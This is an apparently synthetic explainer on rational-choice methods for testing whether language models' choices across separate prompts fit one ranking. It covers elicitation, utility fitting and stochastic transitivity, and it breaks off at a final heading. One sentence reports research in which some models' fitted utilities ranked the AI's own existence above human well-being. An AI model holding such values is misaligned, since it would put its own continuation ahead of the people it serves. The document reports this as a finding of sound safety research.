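# Testing whether language models choose consistently across separate menus

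## What does it mean to choose consistently across separate menus?

When asked which option on a list it prefers, a large language model names one. Researchers in economics and machine learning study whether a model's choices from different lists, made in separate conversations, are consistent. The choices are consistent if a single ranking of all the options, from best to worst, would reproduce every one of them. The researchers' methods come from the theory of rational choice, which economists developed to describe how people choose.

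A ranking is useful because it predicts choices the model has not yet faced. For example, a ranking of 500 outcomes predicts the choice in each of the 124,750 possible pairs. Developers who delegate decisions to a model need such predictions. In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) studied an in-car assistant that picks helpful objects from those available, and just five objects can make 26 different lists of two or more. Rankings are also of interest for AI safety. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for rankings in models' choices as a way to detect goals and values that no developer intended.

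### Menus, choices and preferences

Suppose a town has money for one project, and an official asks a model to choose between an art studio (A), a bike path (B) and a climbing wall (C). A *menu* is the set of options listed in one prompt. These three options can form four menus with at least two entries: {A,B}, {B,C}, {A,C} and {A,B,C}.

A *choice function* records which option the model picks from every menu. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) defines it this way for human choosers and distinguishes it from a *preference*, which compares two options and ranks one as better, worse or just as good. An observer sees the choices and infers the preferences. A person's preference may be a state of mind, but researchers who use the word for language models usually mean less. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young,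 2026) uses it to mean only that a model behaves as if orderings of the options had generated its choices, and makes no claim about the mechanism inside.

A model's preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. They are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the model either prefers one or treats the two as equally good. They are *transitive* if, whenever the model prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a *cycle*.

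When both conditions hold over a finite list, an observer can write the ranking as a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers u such that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the model prefers A to B. The model's choice from any menu is then the option with the highest number. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1.

### Which answers fit a ranking

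Here are three ways the model might answer the official's four questions.

| Menu | Fits one ranking | Contains a cycle | Pairs fit, full menu does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B} | A | A | A |
| {B,C} | B | B | B |
| {A,C} | A | C | A |
| {A,B,C} | A | A | B |

The ranking A, B, C reproduces the first column of answers. No ranking reproduces the cycle, and changing the pick from the full menu would not help, because each option loses to another in one of the pairs. Real models produce cycles too. Chawla and colleagues gave GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, dilemmas about a runaway car. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

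In the last column, the model's pairwise choices are transitive (A over B over C), but it picks B when all three options appear together. A tester who asks only about pairs will miss this failure. These choices violate *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding or removing C should not change the preference between A and B. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests a version of this condition stated in odds.

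How hard is it to pass by luck? Two possible answers for each pair and three for the full menu make 24 choice functions, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that only six of them fit a ranking. Of the other 18, six contain a cycle and 12 have transitive pairs that the full menu contradicts. A model answering at random would therefore look consistent one time in four. Four options make the test much stricter. There are then 11 menus and 20,736 possible choice functions, of which 24 fit a ranking, or one in 864. (Models often answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so in practice each cell of the table holds a probability instead of a letter.)

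The economist Amartya Sen described consistency across menus using conditions stated only in terms of choices. *Contraction*, or property α, requires that if the model picks an option from a large menu, it also picks that option from every smaller menu that still contains it. *Expansion*, or property γ, requires that if the model picks the same option from each of two menus, it also picks that option from the two combined. The last column fails both. B wins the full menu, so by contraction B should beat A in {A,B}. A wins {A,B} and {A,C}, so by expansion A should win the full menu. The cycle fails only contraction. Expansion doesn't apply to it because no option wins two of the pairs.

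If the model must name exactly one option each time, contraction is enough to ensure consistency. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a choice function over a finite set satisfies contraction exactly when some ranking reproduces all the choices. They construct the ranking by placing the pick from the full menu first, removing that option, and repeating with the remaining options until none are left. For the last column of the table, this gives the ranking B, A, C, which contradicts the choice of A from {A,B}.

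Consistency is harder to judge when options can tie. In an example from Karnysheva and colleagues, a user who wants to stay dry likes an umbrella and a raincoat equally, so an assistant that always proposes the raincoat expresses a strict preference the user lacks. For choosers who can report several options as joint best, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a stronger expansion condition, property β. If two options tie for best in a small menu, then adding options to the menu must leave both among the best or neither. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a chooser who is indifferent among everything could produce any pattern of single picks, including cycles. A test based on single picks can therefore detect inconsistency only if it assumes that each pick was strictly the best option on the menu.

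Someone who chooses inconsistently can lose money. Suppose the options in the table's cycle are objects, and someone owns A. They will pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, so they end up with the object they started with and three dollars less. Osborne and Rubinstein show that this trick, the *money pump*, works against anyone whose choices violate contraction, provided the victim does not notice. A model that is offered each trade in a new conversation, with no record of the earlier ones, has little basis for detecting the trick.

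### When a changed choice makes sense

A violation of contraction need not be a mistake. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from 1957 about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon over steak. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both, but switches to steak, because a kitchen that serves such things can probably cook a steak. If "steak from a doubtful kitchen" and "steak from a good kitchen" count as separate options, a single ranking fits the diner's choices.

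Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Anyone testing a model's consistency therefore can't rely on its picks alone and has to decide beforehand which differences between menus should matter.

Prompts make the problem worse, because in a fresh conversation most of what the model knows about the choice comes from the wording of the menu. The forum post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* gives an example. One option is a £10 bet that 1+1=2, and the other is a £30 bet that the smallest prime factor of 1019489 ends in the digit 1. The £10 bet looks better. But adding a third option, a £20 bet that 1019489 = 71 × 83 × 173, suggests that the smallest factor is 71, which makes the £30 bet the best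 of the three. One reply to the post objects that someone who had already read all three options would take the £30 bet from either menu. That is right, but a model shown the two-option menu in its own conversation has not read the third option. To tell whether a model's choice changed because of new information or because of inconsistency, the tester would have to put the same facts into every prompt.

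### Why each menu gets its own conversation

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, can present questions in three ways: all in one prompt for a single response, one after another in the same conversation, or each in a new context without the others. Tests of consistency across *separate menus* use the third method.

Consistent choices within one conversation are weak evidence of a *standing preference*, one that the model brings to every conversation, because the model reads its own earlier answers. Suppose it has picked A over B and then B over C, and is now offered {A,C} in the same conversation. Its earlier answers already imply A. It can reach A by continuing the pattern or by working out what would look consistent, even if it had no ranking of the three projects before the conversation began.

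Experiments confirm that earlier answers influence later ones. *CAPE* (2025), a study of personality questionnaires, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour became more consistent as more of its earlier question-and-answer pairs stayed in its context. The pairs served as examples for the model to imitate.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect in 22 open-weight models. Each conversation contained two different yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own first answer. Changing that word moved the probability of a "Yes" to the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 models, and by 71 points in the other, the small Qwen3-0.6B.

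In some models the second answer mostly shifted towards the first, and in others it mostly shifted away. One model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, moved towards its first answer on 12% of question pairs when the prompt cast it as a survey respondent and on 81% when the prompt cast it as an assistant. So a shared conversation can create disagreement between answers as well as agreement. Armstrong's questions were yes/no judgments with inserted answers, so the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to menus of options, but an earlier answer can affect a later one by the same route.

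When the tester presents each menu in a fresh conversation, the model cannot see its earlier answers and match them. The answers then have only the model and the tester's standard wording in common, so any agreement has to come from those.

### Agreement from a fixed shortcut

Consistent choices could also come from something other than a standing preference. Suppose the model always picks the option with the longest description, and the official describes the art studio in 30 words, the bike path in 20 and the climbing wall in ten. The model will answer A, B, A and A, exactly as in the first column of the table, and it would be just as consistent with 500 options, because choosing by length ranks them from longest to shortest. To detect this, the tester can rewrite the descriptions so that the climbing wall has the longest one and check whether the model now picks it. A habit of choosing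 the first option listed is easier to detect, because the tester can reorder the list without changing the menu.

Osborne and Rubinstein give a subtler example. An employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. Suppose candidates a, b, c and d have qualities of −1, −2, 1 and 3, and a quality of zero or more is good enough. The employer's choices from every possible shortlist are perfectly consistent, because they all fit the ranking c, d, b, a. But that ranking partly reflects alphabetical order. It puts c above d because c is interviewed first, although d is the better candidate by the employer's own measure.

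Choices made by a fixed rule can also fail the test. Someone who always votes for the middle candidate on a left-to-right scale will pick the third of five, but the fourth when only the last three are running. No ranking of the candidates fits both votes.

Language models do respond to surface features like these. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models as judges of which of two answers is better. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers padded with extra words, while the five language models from 2026 disfavored them. Either habit, applied strictly enough, would look like a stable ranking. The study also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Six of these repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Yet rewriting the better answer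 in an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

### Consistent, correct and good

Some menus have a right answer. Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, alongside questions of taste and morals. A model that ordered the cities alphabetically would never produce a cycle, and it would be wrong about as often as a coin. Lukassen and colleagues found a milder case in Kev 4B, one of the typed decision models. It gave the same verdict every time they repeated a prompt, but on everyday user questions it agreed with the reference label only about 65% of the time. (Repeating an answer to one prompt is also a weaker achievement than fitting answers together across menus.)

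Questions of value have no agreed list of correct answers, and choosing consistently does not show that the choices are good. Osborne and Rubinstein remark that a person who always chooses whatever causes the greatest pain is rational in their sense, because the choices follow a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found models whose answers fitted a utility function well, but some of those functions ranked the AI's own existence above human well-being.

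## How are a language model's preferences elicited?

Most experiments build a model's ranking from its choices between pairs of options. The tester writes a list of options, asks the model to choose between two at a time, each pair in a fresh conversation, and then looks for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applied the method to educational theory, traces it to L. L. Thurstone, who published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927.

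### From a list of options to choice probabilities

The options are usually short sentences. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 of them, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Such a varied list can reveal values on unrelated subjects, but nobody knows beforehand how it should be ranked. Buchanan and Foster's *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* instead uses 170 investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. Some pairs of portfolios have an obvious answer, because one offers both a higher expected return and less risk.

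Next, the tester decides which pairs to ask about. A list of n options contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Chawla and colleagues used lists of 50, so they could ask about all 1,225 pairs. With 500 options, asking about every pair ten times in each order would take almost 2.5 million calls to the model. Mazeika and colleagues therefore started with a random set of pairs in which every option appeared equally often, and fitted provisional utilities to the answers. They then picked new pairs of options that had close provisional utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. After asking about those, they refitted the utilities and repeated the process. With the same number of questions, this method predicted the model's choices better than picking pairs at random. This makes sense because the tester can already guess most answers to lopsided pairs, and learns more about doubtful parts of the ranking from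 close ones.

Researchers then put each pair into a forced-choice prompt. Several later studies use the wording from *Utility Engineering*, in which the model is told that two options describe "observations about the state of the world" and is asked to reply with only "A" or "B" to show which implied state it would prefer. To keep the results from depending on one prompt, Chawla and colleagues labelled the options with random letters and wrote four versions of each question. Two of the versions gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes.

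Models sometimes refuse anyway, or reply without naming either option. Chawla and colleagues discarded these replies. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) counted each one as half a vote for each option. The two methods can give quite different results. If a model picks A four times, picks B once and refuses five times, discarding the refusals gives A a choice probability of 0.8, while splitting them gives 0.65.

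The tester also asks about every pair in both orders, because many models favour a particular label or position. Suppose the town official from the earlier example asks about the art studio and the bike path 20 times, ten times in each order. The model picks the studio nine times when it comes first and six times when it comes second, so the studio's choice probability is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. A model that always answers "A" gets 0.5, the same as an indifferent model.

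The number of times a question should be repeated depends on how precisely the choice probability p must be estimated. With n independent answers, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). If the model is equally likely to choose either option, it is 0.16 with 10 answers, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Ten answers can be enough to show a strong preference, but they are too few to distinguish a choice probability of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

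Repeating a question also helps only if the answers can vary. *Temperature* controls how random a model's output is, and at temperature 0 the model gives its most probable answer each time. Zhou and Ackerman elicited choices at temperature 0, as did *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026). At that setting, a model that leans towards the studio by 55 to 45 gives the same answers as one that leans by 99 to 1. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked each question ten times at temperature 1. When they varied the temperature for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the average utilities hardly changed (the correlations exceeded 0.99), so temperature 0 may obscure the strength of individual preferences more than the overall ranking.

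### Sampled answers and token probabilities

Repeated sampling estimates probabilities that the model already computes. Before it writes each *token* (a word or piece of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the reply is a single letter, the tester can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" from one run of the network, with no sampling error. Sampling requires many more runs. For example, Ajayi and colleagues needed about 420,000 calls to ask a model about 21,000 pairs 20 times each.

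The first obstacle is limited access to a model's probabilities. Buchanan and Foster could read the scores behind the probabilities in seven open-weight models, but they had to sample answers from most of the proprietary ones. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) notes that most providers reveal only the few most probable tokens, and that an answer longer than one token has no single probability to read. To compare 300 airport codes this way, a tester would need between 300 and 900 runs of the network. Labelling each option with a single letter avoids that problem.

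The first token may also not match the answer in the full reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable option letter at the start of the reply with the option that the full reply endorsed. On opinion questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion version. Some replies opened with "Sure", and others were refusals. Including an example in the prompt that ended with "Answer: C" had an even larger effect, making "C" the most probable letter on about 85% of questions for the larger model.

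These models are old, and a tester can reduce the problem by changing how the prompt is worded. Buchanan and Foster ended their prompt with "I choose Option" so that a letter was the natural next token. Four of their seven open-weight models then assigned more than 99.9% of their probability to the listed letters. Llama 3.1 70B still assigned about a quarter of its probability to other tokens, so a tester should check the listed letters' total probability before using the method.

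Choice probabilities are harder to measure in reasoning models, because these models write a long trace before they answer. Their first token begins the trace, so its probability doesn't measure the choice. The tester could read the probability of "A" after the trace ends, but by then the trace may have determined the answer. The choice probability is an average over all the traces the model might have written, so estimating it takes many traces. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that each extra sample requires another full trace. Switching reasoning off reduces the computation, but it may change the choices. Ajayi and colleagues found that three GPT-5.4 models chose more consistently with reasoning on.

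The probabilities a model states may not match its choices, so asking for them directly is not a reliable shortcut. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama 3.3 70B almost always named the same destination when asked for one, but spread its probabilities over many destinations when asked to write out a distribution.

### Softmax as a random utility model

The step from scores to token probabilities has a form that economists already knew. A model gives each token i a score s(i), called a *logit*, and a formula called *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities:

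P(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(j)/τ)

The sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature. If "A" has a logit of 2, "B" has a logit of 1 and every other token has negligible probability, the model answers "A" with probability 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2.

In a *random utility model*, each option has a fixed utility plus a random element, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Let the total for token i be s(i) + τε(i), where the ε(i) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). "A" beats "B" when ε(B) − ε(A) is less than (s(A) − s(B))/τ. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws is less than x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so "A" wins with probability

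1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))/τ)),

which is the softmax formula for two tokens.

The argument extends to any number of tokens. Let g(j) = (s(A) − s(j))/τ be the scaled difference between the logits of "A" and token j. If the random draw for "A" is e, "A" scores higher than token j with probability exp(−exp(−e − g(j))). Multiplying these probabilities over all the other tokens, averaging over e and substituting t = exp(−e) gives the integral of exp(−t Σ exp(−g(j))) from t = 0 to infinity, where the sum now includes "A" itself. The integral equals 1/Σ exp(−g(j)), which is again the softmax probability of "A". Economists call this model the *conditional logit*, and Buchanan and Foster credit it to Daniel McFadden's work of 1972. Economists have to infer people's fixed utilities from their choices, whereas anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model.

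This equivalence holds exactly for any network that uses softmax, including one with random weights, so it can't show that a model has preferences. The logits within one prompt are numbers and can always be ranked, so, as Buchanan and Foster point out, transitivity becomes a real test only when the comparisons come from separate menus. The logits also belong to the labels "A" and "B" in a particular prompt. Treating them as utilities of the portfolios assumes that one portfolio's lead over another stays the same when the rest of the prompt changes, which is what a consistency test is meant to check.

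A tester with access to logits can also combine the two orders in another way. Suppose the studio leads the path by 3 when it has label "A", and the path leads by 1 when the labels are swapped. If the label "A" adds a fixed bonus, the bonus must be 2 and the studio's real lead must be 1. Buchanan and Foster recover this lead by taking half the difference between the two gaps. A lead of 1 implies a 0.73 probability of choosing the studio at temperature 1. Averaging the two choice probabilities instead gives 0.61, because the bonus pushes one of them close to 1. Both methods show a preference for the studio, but they give different estimates of its strength.

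### From choice probabilities to utilities

The tester now has a choice probability for each pair and wants one utility scale for the whole list. Mazeika and colleagues used a *Thurstone model*, in which the utility of each option x varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

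where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the studio has a mean utility of 1, the path has a mean utility of 0, and each has a variance of 1. The difference between their utilities has a mean of 1, a variance of 2, and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The model picks the studio with probability Φ(1/1.41) = Φ(0.71), or about 0.76, and picks the path, despite its lower mean, roughly one time in four. If the path's variance were 7 instead of 1, the probability of picking the studio would drop to 0.64, even though the means were the same.

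Chawla and colleagues started from the *Bradley-Terry model* of 1952, which gives each option a single score θ:

P(x over y) = exp(θ(x)) / (exp(θ(x)) + exp(θ(y)))

This is the logit formula for two options, with θ in place of s/τ. A gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, close to the Thurstone figure. The main practical difference is that the Thurstone model here lets the utilities of some options vary more than those of others. Both models depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged.

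A computer searches for the utilities that best reproduce the observed choices, and the tester can use them to predict choices between pairs that weren't tested. If the language model picks A over B and B over C, each with probability 0.73, the Bradley-Terry utility gap is about 1 for each pair. The gap between A and C is then about 2, so the language model should pick A over C with probability 0.88.

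The search returns utilities even when they fit the choices poorly. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.73. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 0.5 for every pair. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the language model was indifferent, when it has a definite preference in every pair.

### How well do the utilities predict new choices?

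To check the fit, the tester hides some pairs, fits utilities to the others, and predicts that the model will choose the higher-utility option in each hidden pair. *Held-out accuracy* is the share of these predictions that match the model's more frequent choice. Zhou and Ackerman hid 5% of the pairs in each of four lists (religions, animals, countries and policies). Across seven models, held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and was never below 88.9%.

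That rules out choices made at random, but it is weaker evidence for a single ranking than it seems, because most random pairs are easy. In a list of 100 options, two options drawn at random are about 34 places apart on average, and only 2% of pairs are neighbours. If a model always picked the higher option when two were more than five places apart and chose at random otherwise, the ranking would still predict about 95% of its choices, because fewer than 10% of pairs are that close. A model could therefore score as well as Zhou and Ackerman's did without having a stable order among close options.

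Some pairs from their lists were even easier to choose between. In three of the four lists, each option named a number of lives to save, and the models almost always gave a higher utility to saving more members of the same group. We therefore learn little about whether a model has a detailed ranking when it picks 1,000 lives over one.

Ajayi and colleagues predicted a language model's choices well overall but found frequent reversals among versions of the same statement. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 other statements. Their fitted model scored 91.8% at distinguishing held-out trials in which the language model chose the statement from those in which it didn't, where guessing scores 50%. Part of that score came from how hard the comparison statements were to beat, since the model still scored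 66.4% after they shuffled the versions. In 40.5% of the seven-version sequences, at least one version did worse than a less attractive one.

Some errors on close pairs may only reflect indifference. Held-out accuracy can't distinguish indifference from a firm choice that contradicts the ranking, because it only checks whether the predicted winner matches the observed one. A predicted probability of 0.51 for an option counts as correct even if the language model picks that option 99% of the time. Reporting accuracy separately for close pairs and comparing the predicted probabilities with the observed ones would help.

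### Designs that go beyond pairs

Tests of contraction, expansion or independence of irrelevant alternatives require *menus of three or more* options. Buchanan and Foster offered two portfolios, then added a third with a lower return and more risk than either, and checked whether the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other had changed. Covering every menu soon becomes impractical, because ten options make 45 pairs but 1,013 menus of two or more.

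In a *budget allocation*, the model divides a sum of money among several goods at given prices. The tester changes the prices and the budget between conversations and checks whether one utility function could explain all the purchases.

To elicit a *stated price*, a tester asks the model how much money would be worth as much to it as a given option. The tester can then check whether the model's prices match its choices. A model that prices the bike path above the art studio should not pick the studio when offered both. A tester can also work out a price from choices. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 immediately and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of up to 60 months, and estimated the delayed amount at which a model would be equally likely to choose either.

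With *ratings*, the model scores each option separately, say from 0 to 10. One set of scores can't contain a cycle, so ratings can't test transitivity. They can show whether an option gets the same score when the question is repeated, and whether the model picks the higher-rated option in a direct choice.

In all of these designs, the model's answer may have no consequences. A tester can instead let the model choose between tasks that it then performs, and check whether it picks the kind it said it preferred. Repeating this over several pairs of tasks would also test transitivity. Zhou and Ackerman used a related design in which the model did not choose the task. They told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay won a competition, and varied whether that outcome ranked high or low in the model's earlier choices. Comparing the essays tests whether the preferences the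 model expressed in those choices also affect its work.

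## How can transitivity be tested when answers vary?

The definition of transitivity assumes one fixed answer for each pair, but a model may pick the art studio over the bike path in 12 of 20 conversations. A tester can either reduce the answers for each pair to one and then count cycles, or restate transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities.

### Counting cycles

With one answer per pair, three options have eight possible patterns of answers. Six are rankings and two are cycles, one in each direction. A model that answered at random would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time. A list of 50 options contains 19,600 groups of three, so random answers would produce about 4,900 cycles.

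Random answers rarely form a complete ranking of a longer list, even when each question compares only two options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at a time. Seven options make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers, of which only 5,040 (0.24%) are rankings.

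Producing fewer cycles than chance is weak evidence that a chooser has a ranking. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish choosing among three mates, counted choices as transitive if rankings appeared more often than the six times in eight expected by chance. Passing this test rules out random choice, but a chooser could pass with cycles in 15% of groups. Other researchers have reversed the test and reported intransitivity only when it exceeded the chance rate. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) object in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* that this test would classify random answers as transitive. The problem gets worse with more options. With five, 88% of possible patterns contain a cycle, so a chooser who produced such patterns 80% of the time would still pass.

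The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine someone who prefers the higher of any two numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is choosing 0 over 2, there is one cycle, which passes through 1. If it is choosing 0 over 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, changing that one answer would restore the ranking.

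Repeating each question and keeping the majority answer doesn't fix this, because it treats a majority of 51 to 50 the same as one of 101 to 0. If a model is exactly indifferent among three options, each majority is a coin toss, and a quarter of such groups of three will form cycles however many times the tester asks. Majorities can also hide odd behaviour. If a model picks x over y and y over z 99% of the time, but x over z only 51% of the time, its majorities fit a ranking, even though it chooses almost evenly between the two options that should be furthest apart.

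### Conditions on choice probabilities

*Weak stochastic transitivity* applies the definition of transitivity to majorities. For every three options,

if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x over z) ≥ 1/2.

When this holds throughout a list, some ranking (possibly with ties) agrees with every majority. Wasson and colleagues call this the *weak utility model*. The condition doesn't depend on the size of each majority, so the 99%, 99% and 51% example satisfies it.

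*Strong stochastic transitivity* also uses the sizes. Under the same two assumptions, it requires

P(x over z) ≥ max[P(x over y), P(y over z)].

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a language model chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then it chooses x over z at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The *moderate* version requires a rate at least as high as the smaller one. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because the utility gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps between x and y and between y and z.

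The strong condition allows less cyclic behaviour than the weak one. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2024) splits the average lead of one option over another into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part. Suppose the ranking part gives x a lead of 1 over y, y a lead of 1 over z, and x a lead of 2 over z. Adding a cyclic part of size b, which favours x over y, y over z and z over x, changes these leads to 1 + b, 1 + b and 2 − b. The strong condition fails once b exceeds 1/2, but the weak one holds until b exceeds 2. At b = 1, the leads are 2, 2 and 1, so only the weak condition holds. If these leads are differences in logits, x beats y with probability 0.88 but beats z with probability only 0.73.

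A failure of the strong condition does not always indicate a cyclic part, however. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models satisfy it, including Thurstone's. This is true when the random elements are independent draws from the same distribution, but the Thurstone model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each option its own variance. Let x, y and z have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

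- P(x over y) = Φ(1/√100.01) ≈ 0.54
- P(y over z) = Φ(1/√0.02) ≈ 1.00
- P(x over z) = Φ(2/√100.01) ≈ 0.58

The strong condition fails because 0.58 is far below 1.00. The weak condition holds, and the mean utilities still rank the options x, y, z. The utility of x varies so much that a lead of 2 has little effect on the choice, while y and z vary so little that a lead of 1 is enough to decide it. Rejecting strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out a single ranking with equal noise on every option, but not a single ranking with noise that differs between options.

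The moderate condition would be a fairer test of a Thurstone model with independent utilities and unequal variances, because such a model can't violate it. In mean utility, x's lead over z is the sum of x's lead over y and y's lead over z. The standard deviation of the utility difference between x and z is at most the sum of the standard deviations for the other two pairs. The ratio of lead to standard deviation for x and z is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the ratios for the other two pairs. The example meets the condition, since 0.58 is above 0.54.

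Some tests require a language model to follow a ranking decisively. The *high certainty model* used by Wasson and colleagues requires a single ranking in which the higher option of every pair wins with probability at least 0.9. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, argue for strict thresholds because the usual 1/2 was meant for people, who guess, misperceive and get tired. But a language model with a consistent ranking could fail a strict test because two of its options were almost equally attractive. Song and colleagues also wrote their condition as an if-then statement: if A beats B and B beats C with probability at least 0.9, then A must beat C with probability at least 0.9. A language model indifferent among all the options would satisfy this, because none of its probabilities would reach 0.9. Wasson and colleagues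 avoid this problem by requiring every pair to reach 0.9.

### Choice as a mixture of rankings

All these conditions test for a single ranking, but a chooser might have several. In an example from *Transitivity of Preferences*, a student offers an adviser two of three meeting places at a time: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). The adviser always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, so her ranking is A, B, C on Mondays; B, C, A on Wednesdays; and C, A, B on Fridays. Overall, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, which looks like a cycle even though she has a ranking every day.

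In a *mixture of rankings*, each choice follows a ranking drawn at random with fixed probabilities. P(x over y) is then the total probability of the rankings that place x above y. This is the same as a random utility model that rules out ties but puts no other restriction on the random elements, because any draw of utilities puts the options in some order. Even independent random elements can produce cyclic majorities. Singh and Davidov mention Efron's dice, a set of four in which each die beats the next two thirds of the time and the last beats the first just as often. Every roll of the four dice ranks them by the numbers showing, but no single ranking agrees with all the majorities.

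A mixture can't produce every set of probabilities. Any ranking that places x above y and y above z must place x above z. If x is above y in 90% of draws and y is above z in 90%, both must be true in at least 80%, so P(x over z) can't be below 0.8. In general,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

This is the *triangle inequality*, and it must hold for every three options in every order. Suppose P(x over y) = P(y over z) = 0.6 and P(x over z) = 0.4. The sum is 0.8, so the inequality holds, and the following mixture produces exactly these probabilities:

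| Ranking | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | 40% |
| y, z, x | 20% |
| z, x, y | 20% |
| z, y, x | 20% |

No single noisy ranking can do the same if the model must follow it at least half the time on every pair. The model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x more than half the time, so any ranking contradicts the majority choice on at least one pair.

The sets of probabilities that mixtures of rankings can produce form a shape called the *linear ordering polytope*. Each corner is one ranking followed every time, and every other point is a weighted average of corners. For up to five options, the triangle inequalities (with all probabilities between 0 and 1) describe the shape completely. Six or more options require further inequalities. Wasson and colleagues had seven options, so they instead listed all 5,040 rankings and had a computer search for non-negative weights for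 the rankings that summed to 1 and reproduced all 21 choice probabilities.

The conditions can disagree in several ways:

| P(x over y), P(y over z), P(x over z) | Weak | Strong | 90% threshold | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.97 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.54, 1.00, 0.58 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 1.00, 1.00, 0.90 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
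| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

In the fourth row, a chooser who never errs on two pairs errs 10% of the time on the third. No mixture can produce this pattern, but it passes a 90% threshold. In the last row, a model that chooses by coin toss passes every test except the threshold. Raising the temperature moves choice probabilities towards 0.5, and Song and colleagues think this is probably why their models passed the mixture test more often at high temperatures.

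Regenwetter and colleagues recommended in 2010 that researchers abandon weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive preferences, because someone like the adviser fails it despite following some ranking every time. That is a good reason when testing whether each choice could have come from some ranking. But a developer who wants one ranking that predicts the model's usual choice from each pair needs the majority choices to be transitive, and the adviser's are not.

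### Allowing for sampling error

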